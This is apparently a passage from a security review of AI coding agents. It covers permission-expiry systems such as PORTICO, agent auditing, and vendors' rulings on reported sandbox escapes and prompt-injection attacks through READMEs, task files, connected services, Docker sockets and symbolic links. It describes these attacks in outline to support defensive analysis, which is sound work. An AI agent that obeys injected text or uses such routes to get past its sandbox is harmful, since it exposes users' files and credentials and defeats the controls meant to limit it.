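Little research covers recording and auditing what agents do. Of the 39 papers Rashidi reviewed, only one focused mainly on it. That paper describes Agent-Sentry, which learns the usual patterns of action from past runs and flags departures from them. Its developers report that it stopped 94.3% of successful injections in two test suites and let 95.1% of harmless runs proceed. Agent-Sentry tracks sequences of actions, so a code editor would still need another way to determine who wrote a task file.

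### Permissions that expire

An agent may need a file or network connection for five minutes but keep access to it for the whole session. Santos-Grueiro calls this "lingering authority" and built a system called PORTICO to remove it. PORTICO sits between the model and its tools and checks each tool call against a contract written for the task. The contract lists what the agent can use from the start, what it may request, which events end a temporary permission, and what is always forbidden.

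In one example, the agent has to add a timeout option to a program, and the change affects two source files:

1. The agent starts with access to the first source file, its test and the command that runs the test.
2. It asks to read some notes on packaging. PORTICO refuses, because the contract has no rule that allows this.
3. It asks for the second source file. The contract allows the request, so PORTICO issues a handle, a reference that works only for that file and that period of access.
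4. The agent edits the file through the handle, and the tests pass.
5. PORTICO ends the permission. If the agent tries the old handle again, PORTICO rejects it before anything happens.

PORTICO ends a permission only in response to an event it trusts, such as the result of a test it launched itself. The agent can't extend its access by claiming the work is unfinished, and a hijacked agent can't get a new permission by writing a persuasive reason.

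To isolate the effect of expiry, Santos-Grueiro compared PORTICO with a version that granted the same permissions at the same moments but never withdrew them. The main experiments used Qwen3-Coder 30B, a fairly small open model.

| Test | PORTICO | Comparison |
|---|---|---|
| Rereading a file after permission ended | Allowed in 0 of 10 runs | Allowed in 10 of 10 without expiry |
| Scripted forbidden write after permission ended | 0 of 6 succeeded | 6 of 6 succeeded without expiry |
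| Model told to reuse an old permission for a file, Git or the network | 0 of 6 succeeded | 6 of 6 succeeded without expiry |
| Runs that broke the contract when forbidden files were within reach | 0% | 86% with an ordinary coarse sandbox |
| Completed tasks that needed extra access | 161 of 185 | 180 of 185 with the coarse sandbox |

The first three results show that expiry works as designed, but they don't measure how often an attacker would find an old permission worth using. The 86% figure requires even more caution, because the same contract defined both what PORTICO should block and what the scorer should count as a violation. The ordinary sandbox had no access to the contract, so it could not have enforced it.

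In tests on 14 tasks from real Python projects, PORTICO, the ordinary sandbox and unrestricted access all finished the work without a violation. In another 42 runs, PORTICO completed 31, while the version without expiry completed all 42. PORTICO failed when contracts ended a permission too early or gave no way to renew it, and when models didn't request it again.

Someone also has to write the contracts, and Santos-Grueiro did not measure how long that takes. If a contract gives the agent too much access, PORTICO will still enforce it as written. PORTICO also covers only the tool calls that pass through it and assumes that the underlying sandbox is secure, so it wouldn't stop a kernel exploit.

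Temporary permissions would suit some of the access that coding agents need most. A tool could allow access to the package registry during an installation and revoke it when the installation ends, so the developer wouldn't have to remember to do it. But revoking a permission doesn't undo what the agent did while it had access. If the agent planted a hook in a settings file, the hook can still run at the next launch.

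## What vendors accept as a vulnerability

A vendor has to agree that one of these flaws is a vulnerability before repairing it. Browser makers have argued over such cases for years and publish many of their decisions, so Chrome provides a standard for comparison.

### Chrome's rules and prices

An older version of Chromium's *Chrome Vulnerability Reward Program FAQ* defined a sandbox escape as a bug that lets malicious code run in an unsandboxed process or get around the sandbox's protections. Google assumes that an attacker may already control the renderer, and it still treats a flaw in the remaining defences as a security bug.

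Chromium's *Severity Guidelines for Security Issues* reserve the critical rating for flaws that let an attacker read or write anything on the machine with the user's full privileges, such as a flaw that lets a web page read any local file. A renderer sandbox escape normally gets the next rating, high, because the attacker has to take over a renderer first. The rating usually drops one level if an attack needs an unusual action from the user or a browser shutdown. Google doesn't count a bug as a security problem if it needs an action that no user would realistically take. It aims to get patches to all users in under 30 days for critical flaws and under 60 days for high ones.

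In 2025 Google paid its maximum of $250,000 for an escape whose exploit worked 70 to 80% of the time, as SecurityWeek reported. In spring 2026 it cut the base reward for memory bugs to $500, according to SecurityWeek's *Google Adjusts Bug Bounties*, after AI tools had made long bug reports easy to produce. Help Net Security's *Google quadruples Chrome bug bounty base pay* (2026) reports that Google partly reversed the cut in October, raising the base to $2,000. Google also began offering up to $20,000 for serious sandbox escapes that don't involve memory errors, the kind most like the coding-tool flaws. It still officially offered bonuses of up to $250,000 for complete attack chains, but had limited them to four and had awarded all four by 16 October, according to OKDiario's *Hasta 20.000 dólares por un solo error* (2026).

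Browser makers don't all define "sandbox escape" the same way. Mozilla's *Bug Bounty Program Updates 2026* (2026) limits the term for Firefox to attacks that take control of a more privileged, unsandboxed process. Reading that process's memory no longer qualifies. But researchers can read either company's rules before they start work.

### Different answers to the same report

The makers of coding tools gave a wider range of answers, even to nearly identical reports.

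| Finding | Vendor | Verdict | Reason |
|---|---|---|---|
| Docker socket | Cursor | Fixed as high severity | Agreed that it was a flaw |
| Docker socket | OpenAI | Paid, but called it informational | Depends on the user's settings |
| Docker socket | Google, for Gemini CLI | Not a bug | The documentation describes the risk |
| Antigravity's Seatbelt profile and task file | Google | Valid, but downgraded and not patched | Hard to exploit |
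| Cursor's working directory and symbolic links | Cursor | Rejected, then reopened and fixed | Outside its threat model |
| Cowork on Windows | Anthropic | Declined | The attacker must already run code on the machine |
| Local pages that read any file | Anthropic and Microsoft | Declined | The user had trusted the folder |

According to Lisichkin, OpenAI's reviewers agreed that the Docker attack was not intended behaviour but declined to assign a CVE. Their best argument is that Codex now refuses access to Docker's socket unless the user allows it, so the attack would use access the user had granted. In Lisichkin's test, however, turning on network access was enough for the attack to work, and the agent wrote outside the workspace without the user's permission. Their decision therefore fits the current permission system better than the setup Lisichkin attacked.

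Chrome flaws that can't affect users by default are often in experimental features. They still get a severity rating and can earn the full bounty, but the usual repair deadlines don't apply. Google makes no such allowance for flaws that affect only people who use accessibility features. Network access in Codex seems closer to an accessibility feature than to an experimental one, because developers need it for routine jobs such as installing packages.

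Gemini CLI's default profile allows writing only in the project folder, but the Docker attack changed a file elsewhere in the user's home folder. The Gemini CLI team's answer would be good if the documentation permitted that change, as Claude Code's does for reading SSH keys, but warning users that a limit may fail doesn't give the agent permission to cross it.

### Google's downgrades

Google praised both Antigravity reports for their exceptional quality. According to Cohen and colleagues, it downgraded them because an attacker would need social engineering, or a user who trusted a repository containing a prompt injection. There is a reasonable case for this, because a security team with many reports has to put the easier attacks first. The attack through Launch Services worked only with an unusual combination of settings, and the planted task file did nothing until the user reopened the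 project.

Cohen and colleagues reply that coding agents routinely read untrusted text, so a hostile README is a normal input. Google patched a file-search flaw in Antigravity that also depended on prompt injection, and paid a bounty for it, according to PointGuard AI's *A Crafted Search Pattern Unlocked RCE Inside Google’s Antigravity IDE*.

Google's rules for Chrome cover a similar case, though they don't bind the Antigravity team. Under those rules, a bug that would normally be rated critical is rated high if the browser has to shut down first, and Google still aims to deliver the patch within 60 days. The rating can fall to low if the shutdown is hard to trigger. By that standard, the lower rating for the task file is easier to defend than the decision not to patch it.

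### Attackers the vendor leaves out

A threat model states which attackers and attacks a product should withstand. In February 2026, Cursor received a report of the flaws that Ravia calls DuneSlide. It rejected the report four days later because its threat model did not cover misuse of the Model Context Protocol servers that users connect.

A connected service can pass on an attacker's instructions without being malicious itself. Ravia's example was the official connection to Linear, a project-management service, which can return text that an attacker wrote. A web search result could carry the same instructions. Cursor can't vouch for everything a connected service returns, and the user chose to connect it. But if Cursor refused to treat all attacks through such text as vulnerabilities, it would be promising no sandbox protection against the attack where that protection is most needed.

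Ravia took the report directly to Cursor's security team, which reopened it on 26 February. Cursor released the fixed version 42 days after the original report, within Google's time limit for fixing a high-severity Chrome flaw. Cursor's final position was therefore much closer to Chrome's than its first answer was.

Anthropic's reason for declining Armadin's Cowork report has better support. Armadin sent the report on 20 March, and Anthropic replied four days later that the attacker would already need to be running code on the host, according to SiliconANGLE (2026). Chromium also excludes attacks by malicious software running outside the browser, and Microsoft's browser team took the same position on bounties in *Browser Security Bugs that Aren't*.

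Anthropic lists network filtering and separate users for each session among the protections that Cowork's virtual machine enforces. Armadin got around both, according to SC Media's *Researchers detail attack chain escaping Anthropic’s Claude Cowork sandbox* (2026). That bypass is a reason to fix the flaw, but it doesn't make the flaw comparable to an attack that starts with a web page or document.

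The attack is best judged by whether it gives local software something it didn't have. Another flaw in Cowork's Windows service did get a CVE number and a fix. Vulners' *CVE-2026-44470* explains that the service ran as SYSTEM, an account with more power than an ordinary user, and did not properly check a folder it relied on. A local program that exploited this could probably have gained SYSTEM's rights. Google rates such a gain as high severity in Chrome when it needs no preconditions.

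A rule that excludes local attackers can't apply to code inside the sandbox, because it would then exclude every escape. The SharedRoot escape used the agent's own code in Cowork's virtual machine to gain access to the Mac's files. Anthropic nevertheless closed the report as "informative" and issued no fix apart from making cloud sessions the default, according to Victor Wynne's *There is a sandbox escape vulnerability in Anthropic’s Claude Cowork*.

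### What a user agrees to by trusting a folder

When Forever reported that local pages could read the whole disk, Anthropic and Microsoft pointed to the Workspace Trust prompt, which the developer had accepted. Their argument has merit because a trusted project in VS Code could already run an automatic task to read the developer's files, without exploiting a flaw in the embedded browser.

But both companies had built a check that was supposed to confine local pages to the project folder. They would have had little reason to build it if trusting a folder was meant to give its pages access to the whole disk. The trust prompt also concerns only one folder. A developer who answers yes has accepted some risk from that project, but has no particular reason to expect that a financial report in it can read SSH keys stored elsewhere.

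Forever's Gal Weizman told Help Net Security that an AI tool is unusable in a project the user hasn't trusted, so "everyone just hits 'Trust'". How much a user loses by not trusting a project depends on the product. Snowflake's *Security* describes a trust screen that replaces the chat in the CoCo Desktop agent until the user agrees. Until then, the agent can't read the project's files, and hooks and connected servers stay off. VS Code's restricted mode is milder, because the developer can still open the files and read the code.

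Weizman's conclusion that the prompt gives "zero protection to the user" goes too far, since someone who only wants to look through a stranger's code can refuse and still do so in VS Code. But someone who wants the agent's help has to answer the prompt before the agent can read the project, and they may need the agent to read it before they can judge whether it is safe. In CoCo Desktop, a single yes lets the agent read the files and turns on the project's hooks and servers. A better design would separate these permissions, so the developer could first let the agent read and then decide whether anything in the project may run. Codex's separate review of hooks is a step in that direction.

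Consent is also no defence if a project can trigger actions before the user answers, as it could in Cursor's command-line agent. Hayes reports in *The Workspace Trap* that three research teams found this problem in Amazon Q, Claude Code and Windsurf, which ran settings from a project before showing a prompt.

Anthropic declined the report that Forever filed on 23 July 2026 but accepted one that the security company Noma filed the next day. Help Net Security doesn't explain the difference. If both reports described the same flaw, trusting the folder can't have been enough reason to decline the first.

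### Fixes without a public record

Chromium's *Chrome Vulnerability Reward Program (VRP) News and FAQ* states that the first person to send a usable report of an exploitable bug in a released version will receive a CVE number. Google publishes the number when the fix ships, and also assigns numbers to bugs its own staff find. In the notes for Chrome 152, Google (2026) announced 327 security fixes and used the same format to list a critical memory error found internally and one that earned an outsider $25,000.

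Anthropic marked Aonan Guan's report of the wildcard flaw in Claude Code as a duplicate, assigned no CVE number and did not mention the flaw in its release notes, according to Guan. Anthropic told SecurityWeek that its security team had found and fixed the flaw before Guan's report. The fix appeared in a public code change on 27 March, a week before the report.

That timeline is a good answer to any complaint about credit or payment. Chrome pays only for bugs that Google didn't already know about, so Guan would probably have received nothing there either. But the timeline doesn't explain why Anthropic told users nothing. People who had relied on a wildcard allowlist needed to know that it had not protected them, no matter who found the flaw.

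The earlier flaw, in which an empty allowlist opened the whole network, did get a CVE number. Anthropic assigned it to the sandbox-runtime library, and Guan objects that most Claude Code users have never heard of that library. Vulnerability scanners typically compare the software on a machine with lists of affected products, so a scanner that looked only for Claude Code would have missed this flaw. The Codex flaw that Fogel found through Git has no CVE number, so a scanner would need another source, such as Mend's database, to detect it.

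Automatic updates limit the damage because most users get the fix whether or not they hear about the flaw, but they don't help with what happened before the update. A team that chose the empty allowlist on 20 October 2025 had no network protection for more than five weeks, and without a notice it had no reason to check its logs or replace its keys.

A CVE number doesn't prove that the vendor accepted the report. The flaw in Cowork's disk image has one, although exploiting it requires code already running on the Mac, and Rapid7 lists no advisory from Anthropic for it.

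### Two scores for one flaw

Even when everyone accepts a vulnerability, its published severity can depend on the CVSS version a reader uses. OSV's *GHSA-vp62-r36r-9xqp* (2026) gives two scores for CVE-2026-39861, in which Claude Code followed a sandboxed command's symbolic link out of the workspace.

| What the scorer had to judge | CVSS 3.1 | CVSS 4.0 |
|---|---|---|
| Does the user play a part? | No | Yes, unknowingly |
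| Does the attack need particular conditions? | No separate field | Yes |
| Does the harm spread beyond the vulnerable system? | Yes | No |
| Score | 10.0 | 7.7 |

The formulas and the judgments entered into them both differ. If the version 3.1 score were also based on the assumptions that the user plays a part and the harm doesn't spread, it would be 8.8, which would remove about half of the gap. The rest comes from the version 4 formula and its extra field for conditions.

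The two entries differ on where the harm spreads. The version 3.1 entry treats the host as lying beyond the sandbox boundary. The version 4 entry records no harm to any other system, which makes sense only if the sandbox and the host count as one. The version 3.1 answer fits a sandbox escape better. The version 4 answer is more convincing on the user's part in the attack, because a developer has to be running Claude Code on something that contains the attacker's text.

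Ratings for Chrome bugs can differ even more. Averlon's *CVE-2026-14095* lists a possible Chrome sandbox escape with a CVSS score of 9.6, while Google rated its severity low. An administrator who patches everything above 9.0 first would put that bug ahead of many that Google considers more urgent. The same administrator would patch Claude Code's symbolic-link flaw first or leave it for later, depending on which of its two scores the scanner displayed.
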